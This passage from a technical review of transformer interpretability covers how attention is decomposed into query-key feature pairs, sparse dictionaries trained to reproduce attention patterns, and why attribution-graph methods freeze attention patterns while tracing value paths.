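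These results are good evidence that the model uses a name's position relative to "and", but they do not test the feature pairs. Testing the pairs would require deleting a query-side feature from the input to head 9.9 alone and checking whether attention to the second name changes only when the matching key-side feature is present.

The role of name order is better established. Keith Wynroe independently made related observations in 2024, and the ACC++ circuits of Franco, Rohr and colleagues later fell into the same two groups without a feature dictionary. The two early accounts differ on prompts where the answer comes first. Ge and colleagues emphasise a feature that increases attention to "Mary", while Kissane and colleagues emphasise feature pairs that reduce attention to "John". These accounts are compatible because softmax shifts attention to one name when the other's score falls, but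 expanding a single score can show only one of the two effects.

### Tables for Gemma 2

All of these studies began with a text. The alternative is to tabulate the pair coefficients directly. This became much easier for larger models after Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) provided an open suite of sparse autoencoders. One researcher used its dictionaries of about 16,000 features to list the strongest query-key pairs for heads in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, without running the model.

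In one head, many of the largest coefficients paired a feature with itself. The coefficients were positive when conditional phrases were paired with conditional phrases (0.328) and performance metrics with performance metrics (0.322), and negative when the two features were paired with each other (−0.327 and −0.324). We would expect these values if the two features lay at opposite ends of a single direction in the head's query and key spaces, so all four coefficients may reflect the same relationship. Another head's list paired a feature for numerical sequences with one for the Hall of Fame and one for surfaces. The researcher found the value side generally easier to interpret.

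Only the layer and the heads to display were chosen by hand, but the results were not tested. The calculation left out Gemma's rotary position embeddings, so the coefficients strictly apply only to a token attending to itself.

Liu and Deng later tried to add competition to such tables. They applied softmax across each row, treating every feature in the dictionary as a separate token competing for the query's attention. This is useful for ranking query features by how selective they are. But the percentages do not describe attention on any actual input, because a real text has far fewer tokens, each with several features at once.

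Researchers still use the expansion on single texts. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a study of dictionaries that span several layers, presents a matrix of coefficients for the features active at two positions in one example. One pair has a coefficient far above the rest. Kamath and colleagues, who made the expansion part of a larger method in 2025, wrote that earlier work had used the same strategy, "but explored in less depth".

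Friedman and colleagues raise the more basic concern that features from an existing autoencoder may not be the best units for describing attention. Such an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, including parts that a head's queries and keys may not depend on. One of their proposed remedies is to train dictionaries directly on the queries and keys.

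## Dictionaries trained to reproduce attention patterns

Since 2024, several groups have trained dictionaries of query and key features to reproduce attention patterns rather than activations. Their results suggest that a few hundred features on each side, and a small fraction of the pairs between them, can reproduce most of the attention in one layer of a small model. But this method scores pairs of features and then applies softmax, so each feature's effect still depends on the features it is paired with and on the other positions.

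### Comparing patterns instead of activations

In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey studied layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero. For each layer, they trained two dictionaries in parallel, with 2,400 features each. Both take the normalised residual stream as input. One predicts the queries of all 12 heads and the other their keys, so they are transcoders rather than autoencoders.

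Let $u_p^h$ be the 64 numbers that query feature $p$ contributes to the query of head $h$, and $v_q^h$ the numbers that key feature $q$ contributes to its key. Leaving out biases, the reconstructed score is

$$\hat{s}_{ij}^{\,h} = \sum_p\sum_q a_p^{(i)}\, a_q^{(j)}\,(u_p^h \cdot v_q^h).$$

The last factor is a pair coefficient, but training determines both of its vectors, so it is part of an approximation of the head and is not computed from the head's own matrices.

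The reconstructed scores then pass through softmax, and the main loss compares the resulting pattern $\hat{A}$ with the true pattern $A$. Wynroe and Sharkey used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, which in its usual form is

$$\sum_j A_j \log\frac{A_j}{\hat{A}_j}.$$

Because the comparison comes after softmax, an error in a score matters only to the extent that it changes the attention pattern. Suppose the dictionaries give position 3 a score of −5 when its true score is 0. If the true scores for the three positions are 3, 1 and 0, the divergence is 0.17. If they are 10, 1 and 0, it is 0.0002, about 900 times smaller. The squared error on the scores would be 25 in both cases. The dictionaries therefore don't have to capture what Wynroe and Sharkey call attention-irrelevant variance.

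Two auxiliary losses pair the reconstructed keys with the original queries and the reconstructed queries with the original keys. Without them, the dictionaries could rotate all their queries and keys together, so that every dot product stayed the same but the vectors no longer matched the head's own. According to a reply to a reader's question, training still converged without these losses, but more slowly and with slightly higher error.

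The remaining loss keeps activations sparse. It is essentially the sum of the activations' square roots, so one activation of 4 adds 2 to the loss, while four activations of 1 add 4. After training, between 14 and 20 features per dictionary were active at a time.

Wynroe and Sharkey replaced GPT-2's true attention patterns with the reconstructed ones and recovered almost all the performance lost when the pattern is removed. This baseline is lenient because, as they note, removing a pattern does less harm than removing other components. The reconstructions looked accurate, with small discrepancies where attention was spread over many positions.

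### Masking the table of pairs

Two short lists of active features don't show which query features matter to which key features. Wynroe and Sharkey give two reasons not to rely on the largest coefficients to find out. First, a coefficient describes features at unit strength, and real activations may be much larger or smaller. Second, some pairs never occur together in real text, or never in the right order. Training might place the vectors of such pairs close together to save space, since the resulting large coefficient would do no harm.

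They therefore trained a mask on real text. The mask has one value for each entry of the table, starting at 1, and multiplies the coefficients before the scores are computed:

$$\hat{s}_{ij}^{\,h} = \sum_p\sum_q a_p^{(i)}\, a_q^{(j)}\, M_{pq}^h\, m_{pq}^h.$$

The loss is again the KL divergence from the true pattern, plus a sparsity penalty on the mask values. A pair that never co-occurs contributes nothing to the pattern, so the penalty removes it even if its coefficient is large. The full formula has one more term, which combines the query dictionary's bias with each key feature.

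The mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 of about 69 million entries, less than 0.1 per cent. Most of this reduction came cheaply, because between 80 and 95 per cent of the features had died during training, meaning that they never activate:

| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Table entries between live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,000 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,000 |
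| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,510,000 |

The last column multiplies the two counts by 12 heads. Wynroe and Sharkey report that 80 to 90 per cent of the entries among live features are removed. Their counts imply at least the upper end of that range, since the 51,000 entries kept would be 11 per cent of even the smallest live table. The share among live features is the more informative figure, and it is still a large reduction.

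All six counts of live features are below 768, the dimension of the residual stream. This may mean that a layer's query-key circuits use only a small part of the information in the stream. Wynroe and Sharkey consider this plausible, and the number of live features hardly changed when they varied the dictionary size and the learning rate. But they thought their training was probably poor, and they had not used the standard technique of reviving dead features.

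Masking can also produce a table that the head could not implement. Before masking, each head's table has rank at most 64, but setting individual entries to zero can raise the rank. The one-dimensional head considered earlier had coefficients of 2 and 1 for the wanted pairs and √2 for each unwanted pair, which form a table of rank 1. Masking the unwanted pairs leaves a table of rank 2, which no one-dimensional head can produce. The cross terms remain in the model even though the masked table omits them.

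### Names, dates and the first token

Wynroe and Sharkey used the indirect object task to check whether the pairs made sense. They examined two layer 10 heads described in earlier research, head 10.0, which is a name mover, and head 10.7, which suppresses copying. The same pair was the most active in both heads. Its key feature responds to names, and its query feature responds where a name would fit next, for example after a verb or preposition in a passage about several people.

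The two heads thus attend to names for the same reason, but one raises the probability of the attended name and the other lowers it. The feature pair therefore explains where the heads attend but not how that attention affects the model's output.

Another query feature, active on titles that should precede a name, also had a strong coefficient with the name feature. Head 10.0 responded unequally to the two query features. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest this may explain why GPT-2 has several apparently redundant name movers, since each could specialise in certain contexts.

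They also sampled features at random. One query feature, active on months, was paired with a key feature for numbers, which could help complete a date. Another, active on prompts to subscribe or follow, was paired with a key feature that carries clues about the subject of the post. Most sampled features seemed to make sense, but many features and pairs were "extremely opaque". They labeled features by looking at the texts where each was most active, a method that easily produces false positives, and even more easily for pairs. They did not test whether deleting a pair changed the attention pattern.

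The live features were also much denser than those of an ordinary autoencoder. With 14 to 20 of a few hundred active on each token, the average live feature must be active on between 3 and 14 per cent of tokens. One of the densest query features had no recognisable meaning in its examples, but one of its strongest partners was a key feature active only on the marker at the start of the text. This pair affected several heads. The query feature seems to signal that heads should attend to the first token, the usual attention sink. Attending to it is a way of switching a head off.

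A query feature that is active almost everywhere behaves much like a bias. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* isolates this part of the score by splitting each activation into its average and its deviation from that average. The product of the average query and a key's deviation shows which tokens a head favours regardless of the current token. The dense feature in GPT-2 suggests that learned features, as well as biases, can produce this preference.

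### Why a sparse table does not give linear edges

One reader of the post concluded that researchers were close to decomposing an entire transformer into sparse features and linear maps between them. The reader had proposed a method for the OV circuit, where a fixed weight matrix between two dictionaries is enough once the attention pattern is known. The person who replied agreed that the OV circuit would be easier, but expected difficulty in "stitching together" the two decompositions and left open how independent the circuits are.

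Sparsity does not make the QK circuit linear. In the running example, each query feature has one partner and each key feature has one, which is as sparse as such a table can be, yet the effect of *c* still depends on *a* and on the other positions. Masking removes terms from a score, but each remaining term is still a product of a query feature and a key feature.

A key feature is a partial exception if the only query feature it interacts with is equally active at every destination, which resembles the case of heads that rely on a bias. Each unit of the key feature's activation then changes the score by the same amount at every destination, though its effect on the attention weights still varies. The feature for the start of the text comes close to this.

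Readers also worried that the dictionaries might mix position with meaning, which would make the features harder to interpret. The post does not settle this. One reader suggested measuring how much of each feature's variance is explained by position alone, and hoped the values would be near 0 or 100 per cent. Another asked for the code and for details of the bias term. Neither received an answer in the thread. Wynroe and Sharkey themselves worried about scale. The mask starts from the full table, so doubling the size of both dictionaries quadruples the size of the mask, and they had no evidence on how large the dictionaries would need to be in a bigger model.

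### Pairing features one to one

A team at Anthropic tried a design that avoids the table altogether. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described it in *Progress on Attention* in April 2025 under the name QK diagonalization, as preliminary work in progress. It sends a head's query and key vectors through separate encoders and lets the $m$-th query feature interact only with the $m$-th key feature:

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_m f_m(q_i)\, g_m(k_j).$$

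With 2,400 features on each side, a head then has 2,400 possible terms instead of 5.76 million. In principle this loses nothing, because we can rewrite any sparse table in this form by giving each surviving pair its own copy of both features. However, any feature that appears in more than one pair has to be duplicated. The name feature in GPT-2, for example, has at least two query-side partners, so it would need at least two copies.

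Training minimised the squared error between the reconstructed and true patterns. The loss also included penalties on the query activations, the key activations and their product, and a penalty to discourage dead features. In later experiments, Jermyn and colleagues trained on all heads of a layer together, with learned weights for how much each feature contributes to each head. They also tried predicting the pattern directly, without softmax. If this had worked well, the description would have needed only the product, without competition between positions.

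The target was a normalised error of about 0.25 or less, with far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. The error target was not strict, since on the usual definition 0.25 leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. The limit on active features makes sense because the singular value decomposition already gives an exact decomposition with one term per dimension. A dictionary that needed as many active terms could improve on it only if its terms were easier to interpret.

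Jermyn and colleagues had difficulty reaching this target with the simplest kind of feature, in which $f_m$ and $g_m$ are single numbers. In almost every variant, roughly a thousand features performed induction, and deleting all the others barely changed the error. When training covered a single head, most of these other features were dead or almost never active. When it covered several heads, they stayed active but cancelled out, with half adding to the scores and half subtracting. Adding more features did not reduce the error at a given level of sparsity, although it normally does for autoencoders.

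The induction features were usually readable and matched more than repeated tokens. Some matched surnames, others matched syllables in words that begin with C or K, and others matched words for directions.

Jermyn and colleagues considered two explanations. The architecture might be at fault, because no reasonable number of such simple features can reproduce how attention patterns form, or something might have been wrong with their training. They suspected the architecture and moved on to features with several dimensions. But features that cancel each other out raise the sparsity penalty without reducing the error, so switching them off would lower the total loss. Training did not switch them off, which suggests that optimisation was at least part of the problem.

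This failure can't be compared directly with the near-complete recovery in GPT-2, because the two projects measured different things. Wynroe and Sharkey reported how well the model predicts text with the reconstructed patterns, and its predictions can remain good even when the patterns are inaccurate. Their table might not meet Anthropic's sparsity target either. If 10 per cent of the 200 to 400 active pairs in a score survive the mask, 20 to 40 terms remain, compared with 64 for the exact decomposition. Active pairs probably survive more often than average, which would leave more terms.

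### How many dimensions a feature needs

A feature in which $f_m$ and $g_m$ are single numbers has rank 1, because the scores it contributes across all pairs of positions form a matrix of rank 1. In a higher-rank feature, the two encoders produce short vectors, and the contribution is their dot product. For example, a hypothetical head might attend whenever two positions mention the same day of the week. We could describe it with seven rank-1 features, one for each day, or with a single rank-7 feature for "same day". Both descriptions give the same scores, but the single feature is the better explanation if the model treats the days alike, and the seven are better if each day has a separate role.

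A head's table of interactions can have a higher rank than any of the features that explain it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the table in the "Aunt Mary Sue" example has rank at least 2, but two rank-1 features would account for such a table.

The question was still open a year after Anthropic's first report. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect that sums of rank-1 heads cannot approximate every real head well. They think most units of attention might have a rank between 2 and 6, which researchers have some experience interpreting, but that some might need nearly as many dimensions as the whole head. Nobody yet has a good way to visualise or reason about units that large.

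Their case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku give examples for both sides. One early head attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, between the parts of a long word, and from one line break to the previous one. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for these behaviours, so several simpler units would probably describe it better. Another head selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it seems to attend more generally to content that the model has marked as relevant. Its activations form one continuous cloud, and Luger and colleagues suggest it may be a single feature with irreducibly high rank.

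The evidence for this claim is limited. The "relevant content" features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, and the head's key matrix moves them close together. This result could equally mean the head uses a few shared directions. Luger and colleagues say they are far from a complete description of the head.

A third head gives a clearer example of a relation that no single rank-1 feature can express. Each of 185 test sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of them was foreign. Of the five cities, the country token attended most to the foreign one in 98 per cent of the sentences. After subtracting averages, a country's query vector had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. A rank-1 feature multiplies one number for the country by one number for the city, so it cannot produce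 strong values for matching pairs and values near zero for all the rest. The head may well implement the relation as many country features side by side, so the example does not settle which description is right.

### Contrasting matched and mismatched keys

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee and colleagues measure the rank instead of choosing it in advance. Their method requires no training or dictionary, but the researcher has to specify the feature of interest beforehand.

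For each query vector $q$, they take a key $k^+$ that matches the query in the chosen feature and a key $k^-$ that does not, keeping everything else about the two keys the same where possible. They average the products over many examples and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,(k^+)^{\top}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,(k^-)^{\top}\bigr].$$

As a small example, let a query and a key each consist of two random signs, +1 or −1, and let the first sign be the feature. When the first signs match, their product is always 1, and when they differ it is always −1. Both keys have the same second sign, so every other entry has the same average in both cases and drops out. The difference is

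$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1 and picks out the first dimension on both sides.

In a real head, the feature may lie along any set of directions, so Lee and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition to $\Delta C$. They estimate the feature's rank as the number of singular values needed to capture 99 per cent of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm. The corresponding singular vectors span the subspace that carries the feature in the queries and the matching subspace in the keys.

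They tested this on the heads they had trained on the retrieval task, where they knew the true rank of both hidden variables. The method recovered the ranks when the two variables fit into the head's dimensions together, but became unreliable when the head had to compress them.

They also swapped two keys' components in the recovered subspaces. Swapping the components for both variables moved all the attention from the original candidate to the other one. Swapping components in random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention, except where the two variables' subspaces covered nearly all of the head's dimensions, because then any swap of that size exchanges almost the entire key.

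The test also exposed a problem with the word "feature". The method returned each hidden variable as one subspace because Lee and colleagues had defined it that way, but heads with enough dimensions used the variable's components separately.

### Categories and boxes in language models

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In one application, they studied filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. They built 2,000 prompts with at least five items per category and chose the three heads in Llama whose attention concentrated most on the right items. $\Delta C$ had rank 1 for each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries). Together the five directions span a five-dimensional subspace, in which the queries and keys for the same category align.

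On 1,000 test prompts, swapping the category part of a key from the requested category with that of a key from another category shifted attention to the wrong item far more effectively than swapping a random five-dimensional part. Swapping the category part did not shift all of the attention, so the head must also use something that the five directions do not capture.

The other application concerns binding, or how a model tracks what belongs with what. A prompt lists nine pairs (the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z, and so on) and ends with a question about which box the jam is in. Earlier research had found that models use both the order of the pairs (the jam came second) and the identity of the object. Lee and colleagues isolated order by contrasting the box at the queried object's place in the order with the other boxes. They isolated identity by changing the object in the question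 and contrasting the old answer with the new one.

Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time. In these heads, the order subspace usually had rank 2 or 3, and the identity subspace had rank 9 or 10. The ranks levelled off once the prompts contained enough objects. Swapping either the order or the identity part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same ranks had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues tested the order subspace with questions about objects they had not used to construct it.

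A one-to-one dictionary with a separate feature for each of the nine places would need nine pairs, which could not be independent of each other in two or three dimensions. The subspace describes the same interactions more compactly, but the categories fit rank-1 features well. Both kinds of structure probably occur, which would explain why a method restricted to one of them struggles.

The swaps also provide the most direct causal evidence among these methods that particular query-key subspaces steer attention in large models. They change only the keys, and the outcome measured is where the head attends, so they do not show how much the model's answer depends on that attention.

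Lee and colleagues use the subspaces to divide a query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. For fixed keys, the score is linear in the query, so it divides into the same three parts. In their example, identity contributed more than order, and part of the score remained unexplained. The division also revealed mistakes that softmax would have hidden, such as the order part giving the wrong box a higher score. If the two subspaces overlap, the result depends on which one is removed first.

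The main limitation, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge, is that the features must be known in advance. The singular directions of the head's own matrix can be computed without knowing the features, and Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) examined when these directions align with features. They found robust alignment in a model whose features they could observe directly, and showed theoretically that alignment should be expected under a range of conditions. For real language models, they propose that attention scores breaking down into only a few terms is an indirect sign of alignment.

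### Splitting the weights themselves

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) finds pairs without being told what to look for and without being trained to reproduce attention patterns. It splits each weight matrix of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into a sum of rank-one pieces. Training encourages a split in which each input needs only a few pieces and the output stays the same when the others are removed, even in the most damaging combination. Because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both sums, each attention score is again a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece.

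The pieces span several heads. In the second layer, the largest query piece is causally important on 96.7 per cent of tokens and the largest key piece on 99.8 per cent. Their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, which suggests the pair directs attention to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query pieces made no distinguishable difference.

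Most of the scores in this layer involve at least one of these two pieces. Like the dense feature in GPT-2, these pieces suggest that a sparse description of attention must include a few components that are almost always active.

In a more selective pair, the query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and its strongest partners respond to "it" and "there". Removing the query piece matters mainly in phrases such as "it is" and "there is". It also responds strongly in "she is", but removing it there usually has no effect because the product is small without a matching key. The detector is imprecise, and a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" several words or even a sentence earlier.

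Bushnaq and colleagues return to gradients between the pieces to follow computations across layers. They describe these gradients as local measures, valid for one input, and say they can mislead, for example when the softmax is saturated. They call characterising the nonlinear relationships between pieces "an important research priority".

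## Why researchers froze attention patterns and traced the value paths

To build a feature graph of a whole model, most researchers run the model on one prompt and record every head's attention pattern. Instead of decomposing these patterns, they treat the recorded weights as constants while they trace what the heads copy. The input to each feature on that prompt is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features. However, the graph applies only to that prompt, and it does not explain why the heads attended where they did.

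### Tracing a feature back through a head

Dunefsky and colleagues worked out this approach for transcoders in 2024. They use the value edge from the background section, which runs from a feature $p$ at position $j$ to a feature $r$ at position $i$, and group its factors as

$$a_p\,A_{ij}\,\bigl(W_{OV}^{\top} e_r\bigr)\cdot d_p.$$

Grouping the output-value matrix with the encoder vector is useful because $W_{OV}^{\top} e_r$ is a direction in the residual stream at position $j$, so we can treat it like the encoder vector of a feature at that position. Without running a prompt, we can take its dot product with an earlier feature's decoder vector to get the fixed part of an edge, or with a token's embedding to see how much that token would raise $r$ through this head.

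To build a circuit for one prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues start from a single feature and work backward:

1. They compute the contribution of every earlier transcoder feature at the same token, of every earlier head from each token it can attend to, and of the token's own embedding.
2. They keep only the largest contributions.
3. They repeat both steps from each item they kept, which extends the paths by one node at a time.
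4. They merge the paths into one graph, counting any stretch that several paths share only once.

Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on a circuit in GPT-2 small that other researchers had already studied. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model gives higher probability to two-digit endings above 37. On one prompt, the strongest paths ran from early features through head 9.1 into transcoder features in layer 10 (counting from zero), which agreed with the earlier research. They then selected the layer 10 features that varied most over 100 such prompts, and computed the fixed weights connecting first-layer features to them through head 9.1. The first-layer features with the largest weights had two-digit numbers among the tokens that activate them most. This was unlikely to be chance, since only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The head's OV circuit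 is therefore readable by itself, although the calculation does not show why the head attends to the year.

Dunefsky and colleagues follow Elhage and colleagues in fixing the attention weights. They do this because an earlier component can influence a head through both the head's QK and OV circuits, so the component's total effect can be "very nonlinear". They argue that the OV circuit alone is still very informative because it determines what the head takes from each token. They list the fixed patterns as a limitation and suggest that future transcoders might approximate the softmax.

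### Adding up the credit

Ge and colleagues built a similar graph for GPT-2 small, with sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs and transcoders in place of the MLPs. With fixed attention patterns, the activation of every node is the ReLU of a weighted sum of earlier activations. They prove that the activation of any active target $t$ equals the total credit of the graph's leaves, the nodes without inputs:

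$$a_t = \sum_{\text{leaves } v} a_v\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}.$$

The leaves are the token-embedding features, the position vectors, the dictionary errors and any encoder biases. The proof works by repeatedly replacing each node with the weighted sum of its inputs until only leaves remain. This is possible because the ReLU of an active node passes its input on unchanged, and an inactive node contributes nothing.

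For example, suppose feature $p$ has activation 4 at an earlier position and feature $q$ has activation 1 at the destination. A head attends to $p$'s position with weight 0.5, and the fixed part of the edge from $p$ to an intermediate feature $m$ is 1. Feature $q$ also feeds $m$ with weight 1. The target receives $m$ with weight 2 and $q$ with weight −1. Then $m$ has activation 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3, and the target has activation 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The credit of $p$ is 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the credit of $q$ is 1 × (2 − 1) = 1. These credits add up to the target's activation of 5.

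The theorem lets Ge and colleagues measure how much of the target's activation a pruned graph accounts for, without rerunning the model. This avoids a known problem with deletion experiments, in which other components compensate for the one the researcher removed.

Their pruning method, hierarchical attribution, removes weak nodes during the backward pass, whereas the standard approach computes every node's credit first and deletes the weak nodes afterwards. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a leaf might have credit 0.6, of which 0.3 flows through a node with credit 0.4. The standard approach keeps the leaf and deletes the node, so half of the leaf's credit depends on a node that is no longer in the graph. Hierarchical attribution blocks the gradient at the weak node. This leaves the leaf with 0.3, so the method removes the leaf too. On 20 indirect object prompts, the resulting graphs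 recovered more of the output than standard ones with the same number of nodes. However, because the threshold is positive, the method also removes every node whose net effect is to suppress the target.

Ge and colleagues start with the frozen graph, then split the attention scores of the important heads into feature pairs. This reverses the order in which a head works, because they start from the output. They can then trace value paths again from the query and key features they find, and repeat the process as many times as necessary.

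In an appendix, Ge and colleagues explain why the later stages matter. Their general recipe for any function of the form $f(x) = W(x)\,x$ is to fix $W(x)$ at its value on a chosen input and divide the result among the parts of $x$. They concede that this is "nothing but trivial" unless one also explains $W(x)$ or shows that it hardly changes. For example, if $x^2$ is written as $x$ times $x$, fixing the first factor at 3 gives $3x$, which is correct at $x = 3$ but gives 12 instead of 16 at $x = 4$. The contributions add up exactly on the chosen input for any function of this form, so their exact sum is no evidence that the frozen part is unimportant.

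### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues extended the approach to larger models in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in these transcoders reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer research model, replacing every MLP with the largest such transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on half of the test prompts.

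The replacement model is too inaccurate for studying a particular prompt, so the researchers build a local replacement model. They add each MLP's remaining error back as a constant and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values. The resulting model reproduces every activation and output of the original on that prompt. The researchers compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and may diverge farther away.

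The attribution graph describes this local model. For ordinary transcoder features, the weight of an edge from $s$ to $t$ is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\text{paths } P} e_t \cdot \Bigl(\prod_{h \in P} A^{h}\, W_{OV}^{h}\Bigr)\, d_s,$$

where each path passes through some sequence of heads and skips the other layers, and $A^h$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to the step in question. A path that uses no head contributes $e_t \cdot d_s$, the simplest edge. With cross-layer transcoders, one also sums over the layers to which $s$ writes.

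A backward pass from the target, with gradients blocked at the attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs, adds up all the paths without listing them individually. Multiplying the result by the activation of $s$ gives the edge's contribution, and the contributions into a feature sum to its pre-activation. One backward pass covers all the edges into one target, so the total compute grows in proportion to the number of active features.

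Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Default pruning keeps about one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges, and reduces the share of behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent.

One case study uses the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote that word's initial. "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns, which the graph cannot show.

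The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts because the graphs explain neither how attention patterns form nor how those patterns control the interactions between features. They also say that they chose case studies in which attention was not the crux of the computation, so the quality of the published graphs does not indicate how well the method would do on an arbitrary prompt.

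### How interventions test the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features in the original model. They typically set a group of related features to the negative of its usual activation, then compare the effects on later features and on the output with the graph's predictions. During these experiments, they keep the attention patterns fixed at the values recorded on the unmodified prompt.

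This makes part of the test almost certain to succeed. If the graph has an edge from $A$ to $B$, suppressing $A$ must lower the input to $B$, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The test is informative further along the graph. If a chain runs from $A$ through $B$ and $C$ to a word, the experiment tests whether $C$ and the word also respond when $A$ is suppressed.

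Paths traced with attention patterns frozen often match the effects of suppressing features in the model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the final-digit path but left the size mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Over 20 prompts in a smaller model, the graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature.

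The local replacement model did less well in a broader comparison, in which Ameisen and colleagues applied the same small changes to it and to the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. They suspect that frozen normalisation accounts for much of the mismatch in size. The comparison does not measure the effect of freezing attention patterns, because they also froze the patterns in the original model. Measuring that effect would require an experiment that lets the patterns respond to the changes.

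### Freezing remains standard

The method became much easier to use when Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work. A user supplies a single prompt, whereas previous tools also needed a dataset and a measure of performance. The library holds the attention patterns fixed to compute exact direct effects, and its developers warn that the circuits often miss features relevant to attention.

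Researchers continued to freeze attention patterns in 2026. Hanna and Ameisen did so for their graphs of the Qwen-3 models, and wrote that ignoring contributions to the patterns is often useful in practice. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended the method to Gemma-3-4B, which receives an image as 256 tokens alongside the text. They fixed the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt. They examined attention in the separate image encoder only to see which region each image token represents, so that they could label features. Their graphs can therefore show that a feature on an image token promotes a word, but not why the model attended to that part of the image.

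The convention has also spread to image generators. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model, and stores the attention patterns as constants. It describes decomposing the patterns as a separate, harder problem, and keeps them fixed for "the same tractability reasons" as earlier work on language models.

### The stated reasons and the likely ones

The reason researchers give most clearly for freezing attention patterns is that credit then adds up exactly across paths. Ameisen and colleagues write that fixed patterns make attribution a "well-defined, principled operation", and Ge and colleagues emphasise that attribution then needs no linear approximation. An attention score multiplies a query feature by a key feature, so no rule for dividing the credit between them is uniquely right. With a frozen pattern, every path carries one traced activation multiplied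 by constants, so this problem does not arise.

Researchers also cite speed as a benefit, though it is a weaker argument for freezing in particular. Ge and colleagues say linearity lets them find and evaluate a circuit with one forward and one backward pass. Hanna and colleagues contrast their method with deletion experiments, which need a separate run for each feature. But attribution patching also needs only one backward pass, and it lets the gradient flow through the attention pattern. Freezing makes the attributions exact at the same speed, but only for the frozen model.

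Another reason to freeze attention patterns is the number of terms needed to explain them. Ameisen and colleagues note that one could attribute attention scores to pairs of query-side and key-side features, but that this leads to a "quadratic explosion in complexity". Their figures allow a rough estimate. About 100 features are active at each token, so a 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions with about 10,000 feature pairs each, or about two million feature pairs in total. About half of these are in the right order of layers to form an edge, so the graph has roughly a million edges. Nearly every active feature at both positions can contribute to a late head's scores, so explaining that one head's attention in full could require about two million terms, more than the number of edges in the whole graph.

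The poor results of query-key dictionaries probably helped keep the convention in place, though this is an inference from good circumstantial evidence. None of these researchers gives it as a reason, and it cannot be the original one, since Elhage and colleagues were already freezing patterns in 2021. Jermyn and colleagues first trained a wide layer of many simple heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer, which could have explained both where a model attends and what it copies. They found some interpretable heads, including ones for induction, but could not resolve the training problems. Later, they had trouble reproducing attention patterns with one-to-one feature pairs. Ameisen and colleagues, from the same company, named dictionaries for attention and replacement layers like the earlier one as possible ways to make query-key explanations tractable. Freezing patterns let them publish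 useful graphs before such a tool existed.

### Linear on one input

Freezing attention patterns restores linearity but not closure. In the worked example for the theorem, the edge from $p$ to $m$ had a weight of 0.5 per unit of activation. On another prompt, the head might give $p$'s position an attention weight of 0.1. With the same activations for $p$ and $q$, feature $m$ has activation 1.4 and the target has activation 1.8. The credits are 0.8 and 1, which again sum exactly to the target's activation. The theorem holds on both prompts, but the two graphs have different edge weights, and neither graph can be used to predict the other.

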